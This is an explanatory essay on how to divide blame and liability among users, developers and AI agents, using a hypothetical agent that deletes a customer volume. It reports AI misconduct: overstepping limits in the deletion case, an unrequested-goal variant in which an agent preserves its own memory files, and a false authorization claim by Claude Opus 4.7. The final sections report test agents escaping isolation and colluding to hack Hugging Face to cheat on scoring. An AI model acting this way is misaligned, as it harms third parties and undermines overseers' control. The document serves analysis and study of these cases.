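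If both agents do nothing, the shortfall is 2. Either agent could have removed it, so each gets blame of 1. If the first agent applies the patch and the second still does nothing, the shortfall falls to 1.1, but the second agent can no longer improve anything, so the first agent gets the entire 1.1. The first agent's blame rises by 0.1 even though it improved the result by 0.9.

Any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry, and gives no blame to a party that could not have improved anything, must also assign 1 to each agent in the first situation and 1.1 to the first agent in the second. It therefore cannot satisfy performance monotonicity, so one of the four requirements must be dropped.

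The Shapley value's result has some merit, because the first agent took away the second's chance to make a full repair and could still have made one itself. Nothing similar happens in the deletion case, where adding the check would have reduced the developer's share from 0.15 to 0 and the other two shares from 0.175 to 0.025 each.

The problem can also arise when no agent deliberately blocks another. In a second experiment, one agent moved a figure across a grid where some squares carried a penalty, and another could override its moves for a small penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first, and the researchers varied that model's accuracy. An accurate model led to the best results. It also gave the second agent the least blame under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

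Efficiency seems more important than performance monotonicity when dividing compensation, because somebody has to bear all of a customer's loss. But a rule under which better conduct can increase blame is a poor choice if the aim is to encourage agents to act well.

### Blame when the evidence is uncertain

All of these calculations require knowing how the parties behave, including what they would have done in other circumstances. An investigator can usually only estimate this from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a further property, *Blackstone consistency*, under which no party gets more blame under this uncertainty than it would if the investigator knew everyone's behaviour. They name it after the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer.

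The simplest approach is to treat the best estimate of each agent's behaviour as correct. In the experiments, this typically gave agents too much blame, and the excess grew as the estimates became less accurate. A more cautious approach assumes that the agents performed as well as the evidence allows. This keeps the total blame from being too high, but one agent can still get too much. Calculating the lowest blame compatible with the evidence for each agent separately ensures that no agent gets too much, a property called Blackstone consistency.

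Blackstone consistency protects every agent from excess blame but leaves some blame unassigned. The Blackstone-consistent versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was small. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. In general, rules that assigned more blame tended to be less robust to uncertainty.

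The same approach can handle uncertainty about how reliable the developer's check is. If the check caught 90 of 100 trial deletions, its true success rate is probably between about 0.83 and 0.94. The developer's Shapley share is lowest if the rate is 0.83, at about 0.138. The user's and the agent's shares are lowest if the rate is 0.94, at about 0.172 each. Giving each party its lowest share assigns about 0.482 of the 0.5 and leaves only about 0.018 unassigned.

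Much more blame goes unassigned when the evidence doesn't show who acted. Suppose we know that one of two agents deleted a volume, but they shared an account and the log doesn't show which one did it. Either may be innocent, so neither gets any blame under a Blackstone-consistent rule. For the same reason, none of the ten marksmen would be blamed if nobody could discover who had the live bullet, although Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is 1/10 for each. This caution is appropriate for punishment, but for compensation it would leave the customer with the whole loss because the parties kept poor records.

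## Whether an AI agent can bear responsibility, and what is left over if it cannot

The Shapley calculation gives the deleting agent 35% of the loss, but it would treat a hard disk in much the same way. If we add the failed backup as a fourth party, its share is about 26%, the same as the user's and the agent's, yet nobody would blame the backup. The formulas measure how much difference something made, not whether it can be held responsible for that difference.

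Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be moral agents, and *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. The accommodating camp allows that a system could be a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough. The sceptical camp holds that current systems are not moral agents because they lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons.

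### Only people are responsible

On the most traditional view, an AI agent is a tool, and only people are responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) describes how this works for ordinary machines, which operators can control because the manufacturer specifies how they will behave. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

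The main attraction of treating an AI agent as a tool is that people cannot avoid responsibility by blaming it. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) warns that granting AI systems even limited personhood would invite "responsibility laundering", in which people say the agent did it. Current agents may also be unfit to bear responsibility. Lima and Cha hold that accountability requires a capacity to act responsibly, and that AI systems lack this capacity because they do not comprehend the moral consequences of their actions.

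But an agent, unlike a candle, chooses between alternatives. The user asked for a repair and the developer released a general-purpose agent, but neither chose to delete this volume. Calling the deletion their act credits them with a choice they never made. They did choose to grant broad credentials and to omit a check, but those choices already carry their own shares of responsibility.

### Accountability without a mind

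Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), separate moral accountability from responsibility. They define an agent as a system that responds to its surroundings, can change state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states. The deleting agent could therefore be accountable for the loss without deserving blame, and the appropriate response would be to modify, disconnect or erase it. The best argument for this position is that engineers can do all of this without first settling whether the agent has a mind.

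*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that whether an artificial agent counts as a moral agent depends on who is looking. It models an agent as controlled by a table that the designer can see, while to a user the agent seems to act by itself. If the table cannot change, the agent is not a moral agent and its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Agents built on language models fall somewhere between a fixed table and a changeable one, because the model usually stays fixed while it works, but some agents can rewrite their own memory and instructions.

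Another objection is that "moral agent" now means very little. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several authors use the term so loosely that it raises no questions of responsibility or rights. It cites James Moor's classification, in which even a safe autopilot is an "implicit ethical agent" and only a "full ethical agent" makes ethical judgements and can competently justify them. Current agents readily produce justifications, but not always competent ones, as Claude Opus 4.7 showed when it claimed without basis to have authorization.

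### The comparison with companies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with companies. A company has no consciousness, yet people hold the company itself responsible, in addition to its employees. List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and controls which one it takes. An AI system could in principle meet the same conditions. Anyone who denies that AI systems can bear responsibility because they lack consciousness therefore seems to have to excuse companies too.

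The comparison with a company is weaker for consequences. A company has assets to lose and managers who understand criticism, while an AI agent normally has neither. Lima and Cha point out that an agent would need assets or insurance before it could compensate anyone. It is also unclear whether the "company" would be the session that deleted the volume, the memory files it leaves behind, or the model that thousands of other sessions share. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special corporation, the A-corp, to address this identification problem. That could make compensation easier, but the corporation, not the agent, would arguably be the one paying.

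### What blaming or punishing an agent could achieve

According to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), people blame one another to express justified anger, reinforce shared norms, reduce bad behaviour and compensate victims. Blaming an AI agent serves some of these purposes better than others.

*How to Count AIs* answers the objection that deterrence requires fear or pain by arguing that agents pursue goals, at least in the sense that their behaviour tends to bring about particular states of affairs. A penalty that obstructed those goals could therefore influence an agent, but only if the agent took the penalty into account before acting. A plain instruction, like the operator's note that stopped Opus 4.7, may have the same effect.

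Reform is also possible, but people have to carry it out. Criticizing an agent affects only the rest of that session unless the criticism enters its memory or later training. Retraining by the developer is a sensible repair, but it hardly looks like punishment of the offender because it changes every copy of the model, including those that never deleted anything.

Retribution is the hardest to make sense of. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that autonomous weapons leave "no appropriate subject of punishment". If punishment must make its target suffer, ending an agent's session doesn't punish it unless it can suffer, and nobody has shown that current agents can.

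Punishment is only one part of accountability. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses Mark Bovens's definition, in which an accountable party must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and possibly impose consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) suggests that software agents could participate in accountability by giving accounts, demanding them from others and learning from the process. This could help even if agents deserve no blame. An investigator would still have to check the accounts, since agents' reports about their own work can be false.

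### Passing responsibility on

A fourth position is that the agent makes its own contribution but someone else should take responsibility for it. Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov take this position in a footnote to *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, writing that, for now, owners and manufacturers should probably take on the legal and moral responsibility for artificial agents. Similarly, employers already pay for much of the harm their employees do at work. Holding owners and manufacturers responsible gives victims someone to turn to without requiring anyone to decide what an AI agent is.

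Passing responsibility from an AI agent to a person or company works much better for compensation than for blame. Paying for a driver's carelessness does not make an employer careless. There may also be nobody to pass the responsibility to. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) imagines people getting used to trusting a particular AI system to settle disputes, and continuing to do so after its owner has gone. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the chain of responsibility may have no unique end where many agents depend on one another.

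### The responsibility gap argument

If the agent cannot bear its part and nobody else deserves it, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias introduced the term with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. Learning machines change through experience, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict what they will do in a particular situation.
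3. For some of what these machines do, nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible.
4. Society cannot realistically do without such machines.
5. It will therefore face more and more harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias supports the second premise with a history of programming. Programmers once wrote every instruction and could inspect it. With neural networks, they can only test the system and infer what it has learned. Systems that go on learning during use have to make mistakes to improve, and autonomous agents make those mistakes where the programmer can't see them. In one example, an adaptive lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and a costly meeting goes ahead without him.

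The weak step is from the second premise to the third. A developer can be unable to predict a particular deletion and still know that agents delete things on a guess 2% of the time. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee that any given machine will behave correctly. But carelessness is usually a failure to guard against a risk, and Nagel's lorry driver couldn't have predicted a particular accident either. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise traces the gap to no party having *complete* control over an AI agent. But we expect dog owners to use a lead even though they don't have complete control over their dogs.

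The argument therefore applies only to harms that remain when everyone has taken reasonable care. Matthias earlier considered a similar case, in which a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of their own, and concluded that nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives a more dramatic version. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, though none that justify it. Sparrow argues:

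1. A just war requires that someone can justly be responsible for the deaths in it.
2. To the extent that a machine acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. Using such weapons in war is therefore unethical.

The second premise would excuse the programmers and the commanding officer, but it is doubtful even when applied to people. In Beckers's example, the gang members chose to shoot, but the leader who ordered the murder is still responsible. Sparrow's argument also requires machines that are autonomous enough to excuse people but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. He accepts this and places even very advanced AI systems in a "grey area" between determined systems and full moral agents.

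The first premise rests on the respect that armies owe their enemies, so it doesn't apply easily to lost customer records. Sparrow's remarks on human oversight are easier to apply. He grants that the problem would disappear for a time if a person had to approve every lethal decision, but he expects the speed of battle to lead militaries to drop that requirement. There is similar pressure to drop a confirmation check on deletions, since people use agents largely to avoid supervising every step.

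### Three replies

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap. This seems right in the deletion case as described, because the user and the developer were both careless and can both be held responsible. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that some harms are no one's fault but deny that this is a problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if the risk is low enough and fairly distributed.

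Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. Simpson and Müller would require risks to be as low as technologically feasible, which could leave the decision to engineers. Courts once relied only on doctors' opinions to define medical negligence, but have been moving away from this because professional opinion can be biased towards the profession.

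Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose assigning responsibility in advance to someone who accepts a prestigious office and, in exchange, agrees to answer for whatever the machines do, even without any other causal link to it. A company could appoint such a person for its AI agents. The agreement would create a real duty to explain and make amends, but it is hard to see how it could make the office-holder guilty of a deletion they couldn't prevent. It would also be unfair unless the office came with the power to withdraw the agents. A user who clicks through terms of service gets neither the prestige nor that power, so this argument wouldn't cover them.

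Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has run four gaps together. The examples below apply their definitions to the deletion case.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | someone who deserves blame | everyone took reasonable care and the data were still lost |
| Moral accountability | people who can explain their conduct to one another | the user cannot say why the agent took the volume for test data |
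| Public accountability | officials who can explain decisions to the public | the records belonged to a public agency that relied on a private contractor |
| Active responsibility | people who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | no team at the developer considered deletions its concern |

A remedy for one responsibility gap may leave the others open. No-fault compensation pays the customer but may give engineers little reason to prevent the next loss. Making AI systems explainable is neither sufficient nor always necessary for establishing culpability. An explanation given after a loss does not show that anyone could have foreseen it, and a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable even if nobody can explain what it did.

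Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to design the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control". Under their first condition, tracking, the system should respond to the relevant human reasons. Under their second, tracing, at least one person involved in design or use should, for each relevant action, understand the system's limits, know that they may have to answer for what it does, and be able to fulfil that role. This is a good standard to apply before release, but if an organisation has ignored it, an investigator may still find nobody who meets the tracing condition.

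### Gaps and diffusion in a chain of decisions

Jiang and Naumov define a responsibility gap precisely for parties who act one after another. Each party acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier ones did. A formula γ specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable. They use passive causal responsibility from stit logic, assessed at each party's turn. A party is responsible if the result is unacceptable and, at its turn, the party could still have guaranteed an acceptable one. There is a gap if the result is unacceptable and nobody is responsible, and diffusion if two or more parties are responsible.

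The order in which agents choose affects who is responsible. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man in matching colours, but they turn up in red, white and blue. If they chose at the same time, nobody could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible and there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chose first, then Bob, then Charles, each man could have matched her, so both men are responsible and there is diffusion. If Ann chose last, she alone is responsible, because she could have matched either man.

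Some responsibility gaps remain under any ordering. In many American states, a death row prisoner receives clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, it can say that the governor might have refused anyway, and the governor can say that he or she could no longer do anything. A company would create the same gap if its AI agent's deletions went ahead unless a reviewing agent flagged them *and* an engineer confirmed the flag. If the reviewing agent flags nothing, neither it nor the engineer is responsible for the deletions under this definition.

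*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) studies one remedy, holding a party responsible for failing to ensure that someone would be responsible. The board could have supported clemency. The governor could then have saved the prisoner, and would have been responsible for refusing.

Jiang and Naumov prove that, when a compact formula describes a chain, deciding whether it can never produce diffusion is Π₂-complete, and deciding whether it can never produce a gap is Π₃-complete. The subscript is the number of alternating "for every" and "there is" conditions. A chain is free of gaps if *for every* unacceptable result *there is* a party with an action that would have worked *for every* later choice. No known method answers such questions quickly in all cases. A chain of three parties is easy to check by hand, but a long chain of agents with many options may not be.

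Checking for both properties together, meaning that every failure has exactly one responsible party, is surprisingly only Π₂-complete. This is because, as the proof shows, the first party able to guarantee a good result must settle the outcome with its choice, whether good or bad. If later choices could still change the outcome, two parties would sometimes be responsible for the same failure.

In a chain of delegation, this means that if responsibility always falls clearly on one party, nobody else is in a position to prevent the harm. Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion of responsibility as undesirable because it encourages people to blame one another or leave prevention to someone else. That is a real drawback, but when an agent has access to live data, having a second chance to stop it matters more than having a single culprit.

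### Voids in collective decisions

Related results concern groups that decide together. Suppose a company lets an agent delete a volume only if at least two of three reviewers agree that the volume holds test data and at least two agree that deleting it is necessary.

| Reviewer | Test data? | Necessary? | Would allow the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
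| Third | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The procedure allows a deletion that two of the three reviewers oppose. This is a discursive dilemma, and some philosophers think it can produce a responsibility void, or gap. Braham and van Hees also consider "fragmentation", in which different people are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. They prove that, in settings like this one, a procedure that avoids both must be a dictatorship, where one person determines the decision.

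In *The Problem of No Hands* (2022), Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte identify exactly when such procedures avoid responsibility voids. The result depends largely on whether reviewers may vote against their own opinion. The second reviewer could have prevented the deletion by falsely denying that the volume held test data. If that option counts, there is no void here, though it seems odd to blame a reviewer for answering honestly. Other procedures can still produce a void even if such votes count.

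Naumov and Tao obtain a result similar to Braham and van Hees's for decisions made in several steps, with everyone acting at once in each step. If everyone knows what has happened so far, the procedures without gaps are exactly the "elected dictatorships", in which every course of events includes a step where one party could guarantee either result. Jiang and Naumov's chains are less restrictive because a party only needs to be able to guarantee the *good* result.

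### The agent's part in the deletion case

In the deletion case, the user and the agent are both responsible under Jiang and Naumov's definition, so there is diffusion. If we exclude the agent because it cannot bear responsibility, only the user is responsible, and there is neither diffusion nor a gap.

That result depends on the user having had a safer option. Suppose the repair required broad credentials and the developer had included the check. In 100,000 such tasks, agents would delete something on a guess 2,000 times, the check would miss 200 of these deletions, and the backup would fail in 100 of those cases. Unless it was wrong to release or use the agent at all, no person is at fault for these 100 losses, which make up the real responsibility gap. Without the check there would be 1,000 losses, and the developer would have to answer for the additional 900.

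The positions also treat the agent's 35% share in the original case differently:

| Position | What happens to the agent's part | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is a tool | it drops out, and the calculation treats the deletion as part of the circumstances | 45% | 55% |
| It is accountable without a mind | it remains as a causal finding and a reason to modify or withdraw the agent | 30% | 35% |
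| It resembles a company | the agent bears it, if it has assets or insurance | 30% | 35% |
| Its responsibility passes to others | a rule reassigns it to the developer, the user or both | 30–65% | 35–70% |

The second row leaves 35% of the customer's loss unpaid, so it also needs a rule for compensation. For current agents, the most defensible combination is to keep the agent's part as a causal finding, transfer the duty to pay for it to someone else, and blame people only for their own carelessness. Leaving the agent out altogether would hide the fact its developer most needs to know, that the agent deleted a volume without checking its contents.

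## Dividing responsibility between user and developer

If someone else has to answer for the agent's 35% of the loss in the deletion case, the obvious candidates are its user and its developer.

### Five grounds for a division

One could base the choice on who set the goal, who chose the means, who could foresee the harm, who could have prevented it most cheaply, or who profits from the agent. Three versions of the deletion case show where these grounds conflict:

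- *Requested harm*: an employee who is about to be fired tells the agent to destroy the customer records, and it does.
- *Vague request*: the company asks for a repair, and the agent deletes the volume on a guess, as in the original case.
- *Unrequested goal*: during the repair, the agent deletes the volume to make room for a copy of its own memory files, which nobody asked it to keep.

| Ground | Requested harm | Vague request | Unrequested goal |
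|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | user | user, but the goal was harmless | no person |
| Chose the means | user, if the instructions were specific | agent | agent |
| Could foresee the harm | user in detail, developer in general | mostly the developer | developer, if anyone |
| Could prevent it most cheaply | user, who does not want to | depends on the precaution | mostly the developer |
| Profits | user and developer | user and developer | user and developer |

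When the employee asks the agent to cause harm, having set the goal is a good reason to hold the employee responsible. This reason is weak when the company makes a vague request to repair a fault, because there is nothing wrong with wanting the repair. When the agent pursues a goal that nobody requested, nobody set it, unless we count the developer as having set whatever goals the agent's training happened to produce.

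In two of the three cases the agent chose the means, so asking who chose them only leads back to the question of who should answer for the agent. The choice of means is a more useful basis for dividing responsibility when the user restricted it. If a user writes "do not delete anything" and the agent deletes a volume anyway, the user has a good defence and the developer does not. A user who writes "do whatever it takes" has a much weaker defence.

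The developer can usually foresee harm better than the user can, which is a reason to assign it more responsibility. With records of 100,000 sessions, it can measure how often agents with broad credentials delete something on a guess. If this happened in 2% of tasks, about two thirds of users would see no such deletion in their first 20 tasks. But users know things that the developer doesn't, such as which systems the credentials reach and what the data are worth. A developer could also issue a warning, which would make the harm foreseeable to users without making the agent safer. Responsibility therefore depends on what each party could have done with its knowledge as well as what it knew.

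The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a developer's check takes six minutes per session, including a share of the development work, and limiting the agent to narrow credentials takes the user half an hour. If a loss is again as bad as losing 1,000 hours, the check saves 4.5 hours per session on average, and narrow credentials save 10 hours if there is no check. The check takes about 1.3 minutes per hour saved, compared with 3 minutes for narrow credentials, so under Calabresi's proposal the loss should fall on the developer.

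However, the check misses one deletion in ten. A user who grants broad credentials to an agent with a check still faces an expected loss of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 hour, so spending half an hour on narrow credentials would be worthwhile. If the developer had to pay for every loss, the user would have no financial reason to narrow them. It is better to ask whether each party's precaution was worth taking, given what that party could expect of the other, than to look for a single cheapest avoider.

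Profit has little to do with blame. A charity that gives away a carelessly designed agent is just as careless as a company that sells one. Profit is a better reason for making a business pay compensation when nobody was at fault, because the business can treat the losses as a cost of its activity. The user and the developer both profit from the agent, but the developer can more easily spread the cost over all its customers through its prices.

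No single ground for dividing responsibility works in all three cases. The employee's intent to cause harm is enough to make them mainly responsible, although a developer that could easily have trained the agent to refuse may also be at fault. For the vague request, foresight and the cost of precautions together give the most sensible division. They also favour holding the developer liable for harm from the unrequested goal, unless the user had seen the agent act this way before and kept using it.

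### How people judge these cases

Carro examined similar cases with David Lagnado of University College London in five online studies of people in Britain and the United States. Participants read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They separately rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. The scores did not have to add up to a fixed total.

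In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asked the AI to "generate money quickly", which it did by hacking the bank. They rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42. The second study compared three groups of 52 to 56 people:

- With low AI agency, the user told the AI to get money by breaking into the bank's accounts.
- With medium agency, the user only asked for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank.
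- With high agency, the user told the AI about wanting to fund a political campaign, and the AI decided that money would increase its own influence.

| AI agency | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Effect size | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 62 | 0.52 | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Medium | 51 | 80 | 0.69 | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| High | 48 | 78 | 0.58 | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

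The effect size is the average difference between each participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

The ratings changed a lot between low and medium agency but hardly at all between medium and high. People blamed a user who had only talked about his plans almost exactly as much as one who had asked the AI for money, which is hard to justify.

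In the third study, 160 people judged stories with the roles reversed. A human who chose to hack the bank after a vague request from an AI received a causal rating of 93, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same choice after a request from a human.

The fourth study, with 159 people, added a developer. In the medium-agency story, the developer had not done enough security testing, which could have revealed the problem. Participants' causal ratings were 82 for the developer, 73 for the AI and 38 for the user. The user's ratings for both cause and blame were about 13 points lower than in the second study, where the story had no developer. The AI's causal rating was 6 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference.

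The evidence that adding a developer reduces only the user's responsibility is weaker than it seems. A direct test did not find that the user's ratings for cause, blame or foreseeability fell significantly more than the AI's. The comparison also uses groups recruited for separate studies, and in the new story the user left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping. That should have made the user look worse, so it may have hidden part of the developer's effect.

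With the developer in the story, participants saw the user as clearly less necessary for the theft. They put the likelihood that it would have happened without the user at 57 out of 100, compared with 41 before. Perhaps they thought an inadequately tested AI would sooner or later have done the same thing for someone else.

In the low-agency story, the developer had discovered that the AI could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway. Participants rated the developer at 78 as a cause and the malicious user at 86, a difference that was not significant. Adding this developer did not significantly reduce the user's ratings for cause or blame. Carro did not include a developer in the high-agency story, so the studies don't show how people would judge a developer whose AI pursued its own goal.

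The last study, with another 160 people, described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the medium-agency story, the user's causal rating was 25, about half the rating when the AI was a single system, although the user did the same thing in both versions.

Studies like these can help predict what juries will decide and which rules the public will think fair, but they can't show that the judgements are right. A user's intention to cause harm is a good reason to blame the user more. But the number of components in the AI affected the user's rating more than a developer's negligence did, even though it isn't a good reason to reduce the user's blame. Carro also argues that the high ratings for developers run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. However, the ratings show that people are willing to hold developers responsible,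 while the argument for a gap is about whether doing so would be just.

### Negligence and product liability

Negligence depends on whether a party could have foreseen the harm and how burdensome it would have been to prevent, so a court can find both the user and the developer negligent. But a business that loses data may struggle to win a negligence claim against a developer, because courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses and the contract between the two companies may limit what the developer owes.

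Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, often even if it took reasonable care. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. Claimants often plead several theories at once. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit by the state of Florida that includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, though the suit concerns a chatbot, not an agent.

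The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, all 27 member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after December 8. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of member states had published draft bills. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and must use existing national law.

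The new rules also make it easier to prove a claim. As HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains, courts can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, and the manufacturer can try to rebut this. If a court presumed that a missing check caused the loss, the developer would have to show that the check would not have prevented it, which would hardly be possible when nobody can find out whether it would have.

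But the directive would not help the company in the deletion case. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers lost data only if the data were not used for professional purposes. A person might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs. The manufacturer would owe that person full compensation even if a third party's carelessness had contributed to the loss, but a court could reduce the amount if the victim's own carelessness had contributed.

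In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some against businesses that use AI systems. In February 2025, it announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless user or deployer therefore still depend mainly on national law.

### Employers, representatives and joint defendants

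If the rule that employers pay for harm their employees do at work extended to AI agents, a company would pay for harm an agent does while carrying out the company's tasks. The company sets the agent's goals, can supervise it and profits from its work. But the developer has far more influence over how the agent works than an outsider normally has over someone else's employee.

A closer comparison is a worker whom one business lends to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith* (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver, who injured a man. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the board liable because the company hiring the crane could tell the driver what to move but not how to operate the crane. Similarly, the user of an AI agent decides what it should do, while the developer largely determines how it does it. This would favour making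 the developer pay after a vague request, but less so if the user had given detailed instructions about how to do the repair.

An employer is usually not liable for harm an employee causes while on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. By the same reasoning, a user would not be liable for harm an agent caused while pursuing a goal the user had not requested. The comparison is imperfect because an employer is normally liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot commit one. A court would instead have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent.

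Agency law determines when a person acting on another's behalf legally binds them. If a company's purchasing software orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100, a seller with no reason to suspect a mistake may be able to hold the company to the order. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent. In the deletion case, the broad credentials gave the hosting company reason to accept the command as the user's. This helps the host defend itself but does not settle what the developer owes the user.

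Two decisions from 2024 concern systems with less autonomy than the deleting agent. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In California, a federal judge let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, which supplies software for screening applicants, on the theory that Workday was acting as an agent of the employers using its software. That decision left open the possibility that a supplier could be liable, as well as a deployer like Air Canada.

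If the victim is a third party and the user and developer are jointly and severally liable, the two still have to settle their shares between themselves afterwards.

In the deletion case, the user is also the victim, so a court would normally reduce the user's compensation by the user's percentage of fault. Many American states award nothing to a claimant who was more than 50% at fault. If a jury adopted the shares calculated earlier and assigned the agent's share to the developer, the user would be 35% at fault and would recover 65% of its loss. If the jury assigned the agent's share to the user instead, the user would be 70% at fault and would recover nothing in those states.

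### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

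OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises and told them to attack each practice target only through a specified weakness. An estimated 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the exercises were scored, so that they could cheat.

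The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They could have refused, since *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. This does not make the agents suitable parties to bear the cost, and it is more useful as evidence about the models OpenAI had built.

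OpenAI was both the developer and the user, because it trained the agents and gave them their tasks. Responsibility therefore falls mainly on OpenAI on all five grounds, although the designers of the exercises may have contributed by including impossible targets.

The incident has features of both the vague request and the unrequested goal. OpenAI set the goal of passing the exercises, but the agents chose means that violated explicit instructions. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, which nobody had asked them to do. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which may explain this. If so, the developer's choices partly produced what looked like an unrequested goal.

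Suppose another company had been running the exercises with OpenAI's agents. To divide responsibility between that company as user and OpenAI as developer, an investigator would need to know how the behaviour arose in training and to what extent better safeguards would have helped. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions, so METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did but would be of limited use for dividing responsibility.

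### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses the company of endangering the public and making misleading statements about its safety measures. The legal grounds include public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Bonta seeks civil penalties and court orders to reduce the danger, not compensation for Hugging Face, so the court does not have to divide the loss.

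Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The allegations have not yet been proved in court.

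The formal epistemic conditions require more than foreseeability. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition also requires that OpenAI had an alternative that would have made an attack less likely. Leaving the usual safeguards on would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it could have defeated the purpose of measuring their hacking abilities. Better isolation and closer monitoring are more realistic alternatives, and Bonta's complaint about oversight is best understood as a claim that OpenAI should have used them.

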